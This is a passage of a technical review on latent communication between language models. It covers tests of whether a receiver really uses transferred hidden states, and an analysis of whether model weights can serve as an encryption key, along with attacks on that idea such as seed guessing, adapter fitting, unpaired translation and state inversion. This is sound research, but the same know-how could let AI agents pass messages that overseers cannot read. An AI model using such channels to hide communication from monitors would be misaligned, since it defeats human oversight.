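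The clearest results come from experiments with two copies of the same model. In one game, the sender reads a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and the receiver has to name the country Alice is in.

| Model (two copies) | No message | Text message | Grafted state | One copy with both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 69% | 78% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 77% | 83% | 86% |

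The receiver can't answer without the message, so the grafted state must carry the location. Grafting needs no map between the two copies because they have the same coordinates.

Unlike the other tests, the tests with different models gave both models the same question. Ramesh and Li report scores for writing biographies of computer scientists and for grade-school math.

| Sender and receiver | Biographies: receiver alone | Biographies: with graft | Math: receiver alone | Math: with graft |
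|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 84.6% | 60% | 64% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B to Qwen-2.5-3B | 85.5% | 89.6% | 35% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B | 94.6% | 88.1% | 80% | 90% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B to Llama-3.2-3B | 79.4% | 79.5% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B to Gemma-2-2B | 83.0% | 84.0% | 45% | 60% |

In a sixth pair, Qwen-2.5-1.5B to Gemma-2-2B, the biography score fell from 83% to 73%. The two models in the Llama pair are also closely related, because Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and training the pruned model further.

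The large gains in math don't show that the receivers use information from the grafted states. The graft changes only the last token's state, and the receiver keeps everything it computed for the rest of the question. A foreign vector there might only change how the answer begins, for example by making the model write out its steps. Some scores without a graft suggest that the form of the answer matters. Llama-3.2-3B alone got 11% on four-option biology questions and 0% on law questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give an answer in the required form. Ramesh and Li's main experiments don't test a graft from a different question, which would reveal such an effect.

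Ramesh and Li also tried a fitted linear map for the Llama pair, which improved the score on four of seven tests and lowered it on the other three. They fitted it on 3,072 sentences for vectors of 3,072 numbers, too few for a reliable linear map, so the result is little evidence of what a better map could do. They state that grafting without a map requires the two models' spaces to be aligned already. Playing the country game with two different models would test whether the spaces are aligned, because the receiver could answer only by reading the graft.

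## Checking that the receiver uses the message

Three different results can lie behind a report that one model has read another's hidden states:

- **Similarity:** the two models' vectors look alike, according to one of the scores described earlier.
- **Retrieval:** a translated vector is closer to the receiver's own vector for the same text than to its vectors for other texts.
- **Use:** the receiver's output changes correctly because of what the message contains.

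A communication channel needs the last of these, and experiments have found both similarity and retrieval without it.

### An accurate map that did not help

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from the hidden states of Pythia-160M to those of Pythia-410M, the receiver. The translated states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the receiver's own. Both models then read the same 396 questions, each of which required combining several facts from an accompanying context. Zhang and Xin changed the receiver's states at one layer in various ways and counted how often its output contained the right answer.

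| What the receiver used at that layer | Correct | What the condition isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Its own states | 8.8% | The score without a message |
| Its own states, inserted by the transfer software | 8.8% | Damage done by the software |
| Its own states plus a small amount of the translated ones | 9.3% | A benefit from a gentle nudge |
| Translated states | 0.3% | Whether they can replace the receiver's own |
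| Translated states, rescaled to the usual length | 0.8% | Damage caused by wrong length alone |
| Translated states from another question | 0.5% | Whether the content matters |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 0% | Whether any vector of that length would do |
| Zeros | 0.3% | The effect of removing the states |

Adding translated states raised the score by less than two questions out of 396 (95% confidence interval: −0.4 to +1.3 percentage points). Replacing the receiver's states with translated ones eliminated nearly all its correct answers. Reinserting the receiver's own states changed nothing, so the software wasn't at fault. The translated vectors had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the receiver's own, but correcting this recovered only about two answers, so length wasn't the main problem.

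The replacement results support Zhang and Xin's conclusion that similarity doesn't guarantee use. The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether a translated state could ever help. As in Kim and colleagues' test, the receiver had already read the text, so even a perfect translation would have left its score at 8.8%. A text message from the smaller model didn't help either (8.3%). The nudge may also have been too small to matter. Its strength was 0.01, and if that number multiplies a vector of length 0.85, the nudge changed the receiver's state by about one part in 8,000.

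Kim and colleagues had more success, but they replaced only the last token's state. Zhang and Xin replaced the states of the whole sequence of prompt tokens, which leaves the receiver much less of its own computation to use. A cosine similarity of 0.97 also leaves an error about a quarter as long as the vector itself.

Higher similarity can accompany lower accuracy. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied models that produce hidden vectors representing parts of an image before answering a question about it. The closer these vectors were to their targets, the lower the accuracy tended to be (a correlation of −0.94, though across only five versions).

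### Similarity, retrieval and use in one experiment

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tested all three results on the same models. The similarity scores were hard to interpret because, in Qwen2 and Phi-3, the averaged vectors of almost any two words, even random ones, had a cosine of about 1 until Cárdenas Piepereit left out the first token. Zhang and Xin's 0.97 would therefore be more informative if compared with the cosine for mismatched texts.

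Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small neural network to translate middle-layer states and tested retrieval on 20 new questions. To test whether the receiver used a translated state, Cárdenas Piepereit prompted it with only "Answer:", replaced its own state at the last token with the translated one, and had it generate up to 25 tokens. A trial counted as a success if the receiver's vector for this output was closer to its vector for the sender's question than to its vectors for the other 19 questions. In the control, the inserted state came from a different question.

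| Sender and receiver | Retrieval | Use: right state | Use: state from a different question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

Chance is 5% in every column. Retrieval worked about equally well for all three pairs, but only one pair showed an effect on the output. Even for that pair, the receiver usually didn't answer the sender's question. A state from "What is the square of 9?" led to text about the area of a triangle, so the message seems to have conveyed the topic more than the question itself.

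The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. The 23.3% is seven successes in 30 trials, and the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 0.016, or 0.047 after correcting for testing three pairs. That calculation treats the trials as independent, but they were ten questions, each run with three random seeds. The same test applied to questions rather than trials would give 0.06 before correction if the seven successes came from five questions, and 0.25 if they came from three.

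The failures are equally uncertain. Zero successes on ten independent questions is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, which is higher than the rate for the pair that worked. The experiment therefore can't establish that Phi-3 and Mistral differ in their ability to use such states.

### When the adapter supplies the gain

A higher score with a message than without one doesn't show use either. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, separate two quantities:

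system gain = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with no message

pairing gain = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with a message from another question

They measured the pairing gain and the system gain for Cache-to-Cache on three datasets and for LatentMAS on two. The pairing gain was never more than 0.60 points, even where the system gain was 15.44 points. The table gives the results for Cache-to-Cache, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver.

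| Dataset | No message | Right message | Another question's message | Average over five other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 30.6% | 42.9% | 43.4% | 41.2% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 39.2% | 52.6% | 52.6% | 49.0% |
| Harder science (ARC-Challenge) | 39.1% | 54.5% | 54.1% | 52.3% |

The adapter can produce such a gain because it takes both the sender's cache and the receiver's own as input. Training rewards it only for right answers, so it can learn a correction to the receiver's cache that hardly depends on the sender. For example, it might make a weak receiver better at choosing among lettered options. Balogh and Jelasity raised a similar objection to adapters trained on the task in image networks.

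The last column of the table shows a test of this explanation. For each question, Wu and colleagues ran the adapter with the receiver's own cache and five unrelated messages, then averaged the outputs. Averaging removes much of what is particular to any one message and keeps what the adapter does regardless. They report that the system kept 93% to 96% of its accuracy. This overstates the effect, because the receiver with no message keeps over 70% by the same measure. Most of the system gain, 73% to 86%, still remained.

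A stronger sender helps such a system only a little. When Wu and colleagues replaced a sender of 0.6 billion weights with one of 8 billion, the sender's own accuracy rose by 30 points, but the Cache-to-Cache system's rose by only 3.5. They also trained several Cache-to-Cache adapters themselves. In 13 of 20 comparisons, the confidence interval for the pairing gain included zero, and the largest estimate was 2.8 points.

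In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and Wang (2026) found a similar effect within single models that insert hidden vectors between two special markers when reasoning about images. In several settings, the markers without the vectors preserved 78% to 100% of the gain.

#### Training the receiver to depend on the message

In Draft-KV, Wu and colleagues' own system, the sender instead writes a draft answer and sends the keys and values at the draft's positions. Small linear maps convert these into a separate memory that the receiver can read at four layers. Both language models stay frozen while the maps are trained in three stages.

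1. The receiver has to reproduce a hidden text from the message alone. It sees the same instruction every time, and each text contains its own key, so no general correction could supply the content.
2. The receiver learns to answer requests with the help of the sender's draft, which may be wrong.
3. The receiver learns to answer multiple-choice questions, with a guard against damage from wrong messages.

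The loss in the third stage is

N(right) + 0.1 × max(0, N(wrong) − N(none) − 0.1)

where N is the receiver's next-token loss on the correct answer, given the right message, another question's message or none. The second term is positive only if a wrong message makes the correct answer clearly less likely than silence would.

With Qwen3-8B as the sender and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver, accuracy on the general-knowledge test was 78.0% with the right message, 36.4% with another question's message and 37.5% with no message. Sending the same draft as text gave 72.1%. Across 35 combinations of models and datasets, the average pairing gain was 25.7 points.

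The choice of message seems to matter more than the guard. When Wu and colleagues trained a version that sent the states of the question instead of the draft, the pairing gain on ARC-Challenge fell from 45.9 points to 0.2. That version still scored 9.7 points above the receiver alone, so the adapter had again learned to raise the score by itself.

Removing the guard raised the pairing gain to 47.0 points but slightly lowered accuracy with the right message. The reason is that

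pairing gain = system gain + harm done by a wrong message

so a system can increase its pairing gain just by becoming easier to mislead. Interlat, described earlier, rewards its receiver for reacting differently to wrong messages, which could have this effect. Papers should report both gains.

A large pairing gain also doesn't show what kind of content the message conveys. A draft usually contains an answer, and the receiver may just be copying that answer's letter. In all three mismatched examples that Wu and colleagues print, the receiver chose the letter that was correct for the other question. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because mismatched messages usually left accuracy near the level the receiver reaches alone instead of reducing it to chance. With Qwen3-4B as the sender, however, accuracy on the general-knowledge test fell to 25.8%, about what copying an unrelated letter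 would give. The system also saves no time over sending text, because the sender still has to write the draft.

### Effects that cancel, and messages the receiver could write

LatentMAS produced the 15-point gain on competition mathematics that Zhang and Emu split into two parts. Their results on grade-school mathematics show that a total near zero can also be misleading, because the two parts can offset each other. With Qwen3-4B, messages lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point overall. Messages about other problems lowered it by 6.2 points, and the right content added 5.2. With Qwen3-8B, messages raised accuracy by 1.7 points overall. Messages about other problems raised it by 4.0 points, and the right content lowered it by 2.3.

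To test whether a separate sender is needed, Zhang and Emu also let the receiver generate a message for itself with the same amount of computation. On grade-school problems, the 4B model scored 2.0 points lower with the sender's message than with its own, although the difference could be due to chance. The message's content mattered, but the receiver could apparently have produced the right content without the sender.

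On competition problems, the 8B receiver scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with its own. But it scored only 1.9 points higher with the sender's message than with one the sender wrote about a different problem. This implies that the receiver did about 8 points worse with its own message about the right problem than with the sender's message about the wrong one, which is hard to explain. The 10-point difference is also only four answers out of 40, from a single run.

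Researchers sometimes use a classifier to show that a message contains useful information, for example whether the sender's answer is correct. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* reports that a classifier can read this information just as well from the hidden states of a single model working alone. Finding it in a message is therefore no evidence that the models are collaborating or that the receiver uses it.

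### Facts that only the sender has

If the receiver can solve a problem alone, a small pairing gain could mean either that the channel carries no usable content or that the receiver didn't need it. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) separates these explanations with a task in which only the sender has the necessary fact. The sender reads four made-up pairings of random seven-letter names and words. The receiver gets one of the words and must choose the name paired with it from four options.

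They tested LatentMAS, Cache-to-Cache and KVComm, which sends the caches of selected layers only. Each score comes from 500 questions in three runs.

| System | Right cache | Cache from another question | Cache with irrelevant pairings | Zeros | Fact given as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, copies of Qwen3-8B | 100% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 1.8% | 100% |
| KVComm, copies of Qwen3-8B | 31.6% | 22.6% | 23.8% | 24.3% | 99.8% |
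| Cache-to-Cache, Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 23.0% | 22.7% | 21.3% | 6.0% | 99.8% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. LatentMAS passes the fact perfectly between copies of one model. With the wrong cache, its accuracy is 11.1%, and in about 64% of cases the receiver gives the answer to the question that cache came from, which is further evidence that it reads the message. KVComm passes a little content. Cache-to-Cache shows no sign of passing any, although it scores 17 points higher with the right cache than with zeros. The test is demanding for Cache-to-Cache, which merges the two models' caches for a prompt both have read, and Cheng and colleagues don't claim that its gains on ordinary benchmarks are false.

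On ordinary benchmarks, the content of LatentMAS messages hardly affected accuracy. For each of seven combinations of a Qwen3 model and a dataset, Cheng and colleagues ruled out a difference of more than 2.8 points between matched and mismatched caches. LatentMAS's reported improvement over text was also 2.8 points. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while a mismatched cache lowered it by only 0.4. Random caches reduced the score to 0 out of 2,500. Beating zeros or random numbers is therefore poor evidence of communication, because both can disrupt a receiver that would do well with any normal cache.

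#### Diffusion language models

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) reports matched-message tests on models that start from masked text and revise it in several passes. Two or more agents each hold part of the information and exchange messages made of four vectors of 128 numbers each. Training adjusts only the parts that write and read messages, separately for each task.

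| Task | No message | Right message | Another example's message | One late message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of made-up facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% | – |
| Looking up a code that another agent holds | 9.8% | 100% | 0% | 10.8% |
| Science questions with two facts split between agents | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% | 87.8% |

Gazzaev and colleagues also changed which fact the sender held. The receiver switched to the answer implied by the new fact in 72.9% of cases on the first task and in all cases on the second. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because it shows that the message determines which answer the receiver gives.

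On the science questions, the pairing gain is 34 points, but only 8.2 of those are improvement over sending no message. The other 25.8 arise because a mismatched message lowers the score below what the receiver gets with no message. Training encouraged each message to preserve the answer label, so a mismatched message may act as a confident wrong answer.

Timing also affected the results. In the code task, one agent must first learn which code the other needs, so a single message at the end comes too late. On the science questions, each agent can interpret its own fact first, and one late message scored 7 points higher than four rounds of exchange.

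### A protocol for testing a channel

The audit by Cheng and colleagues is the best template for a new test. The tester changes only the message and keeps the questions, prompts, models and decoding settings the same. The table also includes the checks on the receiver's own states from Zhang and Xin and from Zhang and Emu.

| Condition | What it checks | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Whether the channel helps at all | The right message scores no higher |
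| Zeros | Whether the adapter or the extra positions supply the gain | Zeros score as high as the right message |
| Random vectors with the same average and spread | Whether any input of that size would do | Random vectors score as high as the right message |
| Message from another question in the same dataset | Whether the specific content matters | The score stays the same as with the right message |
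| Receiver's own state, reinserted | Whether the software works | The output changes |
| Message generated by the receiver | Whether a separate sender is needed | It scores as high as the sender's message |
| The sender's information as text | Whether the receiver can do the task, and whether hidden states beat text | A low score means the task can't test the channel; a score above that of hidden states means text is the better choice |
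| A task in which only the sender has the fact | Whether usable content gets across | The right message scores no better than guessing |

If there is time for only two of these checks, they should be the mismatched message and the sender-only fact, ideally together. The tester should also count how often the receiver gives the answer that belongs to the mismatched message, to distinguish a receiver that reads the wrong message from one that is only disrupted by it.

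The number of questions determines how small an effect the test can detect. Suppose two conditions differ little in overall accuracy, but on a share d of the n questions, one gets the answer right and the other doesn't. The 95% margin of error for the difference in accuracy is then about

1.96 × √(d/n)

When d is 10%, the margin is about 6 points with 100 questions and about 2 points with 1,000. Running the same 100 questions with more seeds averages out randomness in the decoding, but it doesn't make up for having too few questions.

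## Whether a model's weights can act as a key

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Okatan and colleagues propose that a trained network's weights can serve as such a key, because decoders trained from other seeds read their copying network's representations no better than blind guessing. The result is solid for the decoders they tried, but a key also has to withstand outsiders who use better methods than applying a decoder from another seed.

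### The claim and its premises

In the proposed scheme, the sender and receiver hold the same trained model. The sender encodes a message as a hidden representation and sends it openly, and the receiver decodes it. The architecture, training data and training recipe are public, and only the weights are secret. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a cryptographic system should stay secure even if outsiders know everything about it except the key.

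The scheme depends on four premises:

- Both parties keep the weights secret.
- Outsiders cannot run the encoder on messages of their choice.
- Outsiders cannot find out which message belongs to which representation. Okatan and colleagues concede that they might if the messages follow patterns.
- Models trained from different seeds cannot read each other's representations.

Okatan and colleagues consider outsiders who try a decoder from another seed, who use a limited number of known messages to fit an adapter or train a substitute decoder, or who send forged representations. Their security goal requires only that an outsider without the weights stays near chance "in the zero-shot setting", so it does not cover outsiders who fit an adapter. Their experiments test only mismatched decoders.

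They also acknowledge that they have no reduction to a hard problem, which would be a proof that breaking the scheme also solves a mathematical problem experts have long failed to solve efficiently. The standard cipher AES has no such proof either, so the lack of one isn't fatal. But confidence in AES comes from more than two decades of public attempts to break it, and the copying network has had no comparable testing.

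Some information leaks without any attack. The encoder always produces the same vectors for the same message, so an eavesdropper can tell when a message repeats. The eavesdropper can also tell a message's length from the number of vectors.

| What the outsider has | What they can try | Result in *Keys in the Weights* |
|---|---|---|
| A decoder from another seed | Decode directly | Chance-level accuracy |
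| The public recipe and computing time | Retrain with one seed after another | Not tried, but retraining with the right seed gave a working decoder |
| Some messages and their representations | Fit an adapter or train a new decoder | Not tried |
| Many representations, but no messages | Translate them without pairs | Not tried |
| The encoder's weights | Search for the input, or produce pairs at will | Not tried |

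### Guessing the seed

When the recipe is public and training is repeatable, the seed determines all of the copying network's roughly seven million weights. Retraining with the same seed matched the original bit for bit. There are therefore no more possible keys than there are seeds, far fewer than if each weight were chosen at random.

An outsider can therefore train a model for each seed and test it by decoding an intercepted representation and encoding the result again. The new vectors will match the intercepted ones if the seed is right and the decoding has no errors, while a match with a wrong seed is extremely unlikely. This test works even for random strings, which nobody could recognize as correct by reading them.

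Suppose each retraining takes one minute, which is probably an overestimate, since training the copying network takes only 376 updates. Trying 1,000 seeds would take 17 hours. Trying all 2³² possible 32-bit seeds would take about 8,200 years on one machine, or about ten months on 10,000 machines. On average, the outsider would find the right seed halfway through. People also tend to pick seeds that are easy to guess. Okatan and colleagues used 111, 222 and 333, so someone counting up from zero would reach 111 in less than two hours.

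The outsider may need similar hardware and the same software versions to get an exact copy, and nobody has tested how well a slightly different copy would decode. The attack also takes far more computation for large language models, where a single guess could require months of training. A long random seed stops the attack even for small models. With 64 random bits, the search would take 10,000 machines about 3.5 billion years, if the software uses the whole seed. Some random-number generators keep only 32 bits.

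### Using known messages

An outsider who knows some of the messages can try to build an adapter in five steps.

1. Train a copying network from the public recipe, using any seed.
2. Encode the known messages with it.
3. Pair each intercepted vector with the new network's vector for the same position in the same message.
4. Fit a map from the intercepted vectors to the new network's vectors.
5. Convert other intercepted representations with this map and read them with the new network's decoder.

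Each vector has 256 numbers, so 257 independent pairs determine the map if the relation between the two networks is exactly affine. An average message has 19 characters and produces 21 vectors, including those for the start and end markers, so thirteen messages would be enough, or fourteen if the markers' vectors hardly vary. If the relation is only approximately affine, it could take ten times as many messages.

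Nobody has shown that the relation is affine in this case. It is plausible given Okatan and colleagues' explanation that one network's representation is "effectively in a random basis from the other's perspective". If the basis were the only difference, an adapter could remove it completely. But real networks may differ in other ways. In Truong and Phan's digit networks, for example, a fitted rotation left an error of 12% to 19%, and it is unclear how much error the copying decoder could tolerate.

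A small experiment would settle the question. A researcher would train two copying networks from different seeds, fit orthogonal, affine and small nonlinear maps between their hidden vectors on 13, 130 and 1,300 messages, and check whether either network's decoder can read the other's converted vectors for several hundred new strings. This should take little time because Okatan and colleagues have published their code and data.

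Even if all the maps failed, the outsider could train a new decoder on the known messages and their vectors. The original decoder learned this code from 6,000 strings, so a similar number of known messages would very probably be enough. So the open question is whether breaking the scheme takes about a dozen known messages or a few thousand.

#### A secret rotation

*SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026) measured how quickly known messages reveal a key when the relation is a rotation. The test used text embeddings shortened to 192 numbers and rotated by a secret matrix. An attacker who knew some original vectors and their rotated versions estimated the rotation by Procrustes alignment, then used the estimate to look up 400 other vectors in a collection of 10,000 documents.

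| Known pairs | Average cosine with the true vector | Right document ranked first | Right document in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 0.38 | 72.2% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 0.62 | 100% | 100% |
| 192 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

The attacker recovered the rotation almost exactly when the number of pairs equaled the number of dimensions. Far fewer pairs were enough to identify documents, because a rough estimate of a vector can still be closer to the right document's vector than to any other. An outsider who wants to decode an unknown string has no list of candidates, so they would need a more accurate map.

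*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) describes the same weakness in a system that hides a language model's internal states from the server computing them. A secret rotation stops the server from looking up each state in the model's public table of token embeddings, but does not rule out attacks that first work out the rotation.

#### Recovering text from a few pairs

A linear map between two models' ordinary text embeddings can expose much of the text, even though the relation between the embeddings is not exactly linear. In *ALGEN*, Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) first trained a generator on 150,000 public sentences to turn their own encoder's embeddings into text. They then fitted a least-squares map from another encoder's embeddings to those of their own encoder and passed the converted embeddings to the generator.

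With 1,000 known pairs, the attack had a Rouge-L score of 45.8 on embeddings from a T5 model and about 41 on those from two OpenAI models. Rouge-L measures, from 0 to 100, how much of the original wording appears in the same order in the recovered text. The generator scored only 54.2 on its own encoder's embeddings, so the map lost relatively little. With 30 pairs, the attack scored above 20.

They also call the attack partially successful with a single pair, but it scored about 10, compared with 7.1 for random vectors. Some attacks need no known pairs, including Zero2Text, which *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes. Zero2Text generates candidate sentences and refines them by querying the target's encoder, but Okatan and colleagues' premises rule out such queries.

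These results don't apply directly to the copying network. Text encoders learn to place similar texts close together, which gives different models a similar geometry, but the copying network isn't trained to do this. On the other hand, the copying network sends a vector for every character, while a text embedding compresses a whole text into one vector.

#### Where known messages come from

Real messages often contain greetings, headers or standard phrases. Some become public later, or report something an outsider can observe. Cryptographers therefore expect a modern cipher to stay secure even when an attacker knows, or has chosen, many of the messages. Okatan and colleagues suggest using their scheme in aviation, where many messages have fixed formats and contain facts such as an aircraft's position.

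The same pairs could help an outsider forge messages. A map fitted in the opposite direction would convert representations from the outsider's encoder into the receiver's coordinates. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) points out that forging a valid query to a protected search system doesn't require recovering anyone's original vector. A scheme that makes messages hard to read might therefore still let outsiders forge them. An outsider can also record a genuine representation and resend it without understanding it.

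### Translating without known messages

An outsider who has only intercepted representations cannot fit an adapter in the usual way, but may be able to fit one using the overall arrangement of the vectors. If both models place a large cluster of texts near two smaller ones, those clusters probably correspond.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced vec2vec, a method that uses such patterns to translate text embeddings. It needs one collection of vectors from an unknown encoder and another from an encoder the attacker can run. The two collections come from different texts. As in the Universal Activation Bus, each model has adapters into and out of a common space, with a shared network in between. Training pursues four goals:

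- **Reconstruction:** a vector that enters the common space and returns to its own model's coordinates should be unchanged.
- **Cycle consistency:** a vector translated into the other model's coordinates and back should return to where it started.
- **Preserved similarities:** the dot products between vectors should stay the same after translation.
- **Realistic output:** a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it. Another discriminator does the same inside the common space.

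Jha and colleagues trained the system on a million vectors from each encoder and tested 20 directions between five encoders. A translated vector was closest to the right match among 8,192 candidates 82% to 100% of the time. In six directions, the encoders were so similar that untranslated vectors already scored 99% or more. Untranslated vectors scored about zero in the other 14, so only those directions really test the translation.

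They also converted embeddings of 50 company emails and used an existing tool to turn the results into text. For some pairs of encoders, the text revealed information about up to 80% of the emails, according to a language model used as a judge. The reconstructions were rough but included names, dates and financial details.

The method's accuracy in the 14 harder directions fell to between 1% and 60% on medical records, which differ greatly from the encyclopedia text used for training. Several translations to or from CLIP, an encoder trained on both images and text, produced almost no correct matches. In one direction, accuracy was 1% with 10,000 vectors from the unknown encoder, 81% with 50,000, and 92% with a million. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

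#### A faster linear method

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the adversarial training with a linear map and a more direct procedure.

1. Center the vectors from each encoder and scale them to the same length.
2. Divide each collection into 20 clusters and find the pairing of clusters under which the similarities between them agree best.
3. Repeat this 30 times with different random clusterings, to reduce the effect of wrong pairings.
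4. Describe every vector by its similarity to the matched cluster centers, which serve as anchors.
5. Pair each vector with the average of the 50 vectors in the other collection whose descriptions are closest.
6. Fit a rotation to these approximate pairs, then improve it by repeatedly converting the vectors, finding new neighbors and fitting again.

For the same 20 directions, accuracy was 96% to 100%. Dar used only about 26,000 vectors from each encoder, and a run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. One pair of encoders needed more clusters, and its runs still occasionally ended at about 90% accuracy.

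#### When the arrangement of vectors is not enough

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that the averages and covariances of whitened vectors can't be used to find a rotation, because they are the same after any rotation. An unpaired method therefore has to use finer structure, such as clusters.

Even perfect knowledge of the vectors' distribution may leave several possible maps between two models. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) proves that the right map is unique exactly when the data have no symmetry. A symmetry is a rearrangement of the data that preserves both the distances between items and how common each item is. The proof assumes that the data form a smooth, connected surface and that each model maps this surface smoothly and reversibly to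 its own vectors. The models may stretch or bend the surface, because the proof uses distances along the data surface itself.

Syrota and colleagues' method aligned models of face photographs in 28 of 35 attempts. In the seven failures, it mostly matched faces to their mirror images. A mirrored face is about as common as the original, so swapping left and right is almost a symmetry of the data.

The copying network's messages are an extreme case because every character is equally common and placed at random, so swapping "a" and "b" throughout leaves the distribution of strings unchanged. The same is true of all 83! ways to rename the 83 characters, a number with 125 digits. Strings are not smooth surfaces, so the proof doesn't apply directly, but the obstacle looks similar. An outsider who saw only representations of random strings might be able to group vectors by character without learning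 which character each group represents.

Messages in a natural language remove most of this protection. In English, "e" is much more common than "q", and "u" usually follows "q". Codebreakers have long used such patterns to solve ciphers that replace each letter with another symbol. About 1,200 average-length messages from the copying network would provide as many vectors as Dar used. But each of Dar's vectors represented a whole text, and neither Dar nor Jha and colleagues tested vectors for single characters or tokens.

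### Inverting a representation with the encoder's weights

Anyone who gets the encoder's weights can recover the messages. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a standard language model is almost surely injective, meaning that two different texts always produce different hidden states at their last token. This holds for all weights except a set that random initialization has zero probability of picking.

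For two different texts s and s′, let r(s; θ) be the last token's state in a model with weights θ, and let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The texts collide when h(θ) = 0. The model's operations are smooth enough that h is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Some choices of weights separate the two texts, so h is not zero everywhere, and random starting weights almost surely avoid a collision. The weights almost surely still avoid one after gradient descent, because its steps cannot collapse a region of weights that has volume into a set that has none.

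The proof assumes exact arithmetic, smooth activation functions and ordinary gradient descent, but real models use rounded numbers and are usually trained with Adam. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also searched for collisions among 100,000 texts in several models, and found none in about five billion comparisons. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.62 apart, far above the collision threshold of 0.000001.

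Injectivity guarantees that the representation identifies the text, but it doesn't provide a way to find the text. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers it one token at a time. It tries tokens from the vocabulary in the first position, computes the state each would produce, and keeps the one that matches the observed state. It then does the same for the next position. A text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes at most 12.8 million trials, far fewer than the 128,000¹⁰⁰ possible texts of that length.

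The algorithm needs the model's weights and the states of all positions at one layer. It also requires a model in which each state depends only on the current and earlier tokens. Recovering a text efficiently from the last state alone remains an open problem.

The copying network's encoder doesn't meet this requirement, because each of its vectors can also depend on later characters. But someone with the encoder's weights doesn't need SIPIT, because they can encode as many strings as they like and train a decoder on the resulting pairs.

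Anyone who can send messages in this scheme can therefore learn to read them. In public-key encryption, by contrast, the receiver can publish the key for sending and keep the key for reading secret. An outsider who gets hold of a single sending device can learn to read all messages encoded with the same weights. The scheme also offers no protection if the parties use a language model with openly available weights, since anyone can get the key.

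### Evidence in the scheme's favor

Alignment sometimes fails, which suggests that representations are not always easy to translate. In Marincat's audit, every fitted map failed in all 26 directions between relays with different starting weights. Kim and colleagues screened nine language models for their common space, and five did not match the reference model.

These results are still weak evidence of secrecy, because Marincat's nine fitting values were too few to determine a map, and a more flexible map can succeed where a simple one fails. Syrota and colleagues compared image models trained on pictures of clothing under two different assumptions about how the hidden vectors should be distributed. With known pairs, a rigid map correctly matched 7% of the pictures and a flexible one 99.8%. Their unpaired method reached 87%, but it measures distances using both models' decoders, which an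 outsider would not have.

Keeping the training data secret is a stronger defense against seed guessing, because an outsider can't repeat the training without it. But secret data doesn't necessarily prevent translation. Syrota and colleagues trained models of gene activity on separate sets of human lung cells and aligned them without paired examples. They found the exact match in the other model for up to 38% of 10,000 new cells, compared with one in 10,000 by guessing. Vec2vec also translates between encoders trained on different data.

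Secret randomness has a similar effect. The two parties could use a long random seed, or add secret random numbers to the starting weights and then destroy the record of those numbers. An attacker would have no realistic chance of guessing the seed or the numbers, but known messages would help as much as before, because an adapter is fitted to the finished models and doesn't depend on how their weights were produced.

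The scheme is hardest to attack when the messages are random strings, no outsider ever learns one, and both devices are secure. An outsider would then have to translate the hidden representations without paired examples, which might be impossible. These conditions are much stricter than those under which ordinary ciphers are considered secure.

### Earlier attempts at neural cryptography

In 2002, Kanter, Kinzel and Kanter proposed using neural networks to let two parties agree on a secret key over a public channel. Each party has a small network with random weights. Both networks receive the same public inputs. The parties announce the outputs and adjust their weights by a fixed rule. The two sets of weights gradually become identical and can then serve as a key.

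An eavesdropper who trains a similar network on the same exchange usually falls behind. Klimov, Mityagin and Shamir confirmed and explained this in the same year, but they also broke the method in three other ways. One of these attacks simulates a population of networks and keeps the most successful ones. The obvious attack on both this method and the one in *Keys in the Weights* is to use another network of the same kind, and the failure of that attack is only weak evidence that others would fail.

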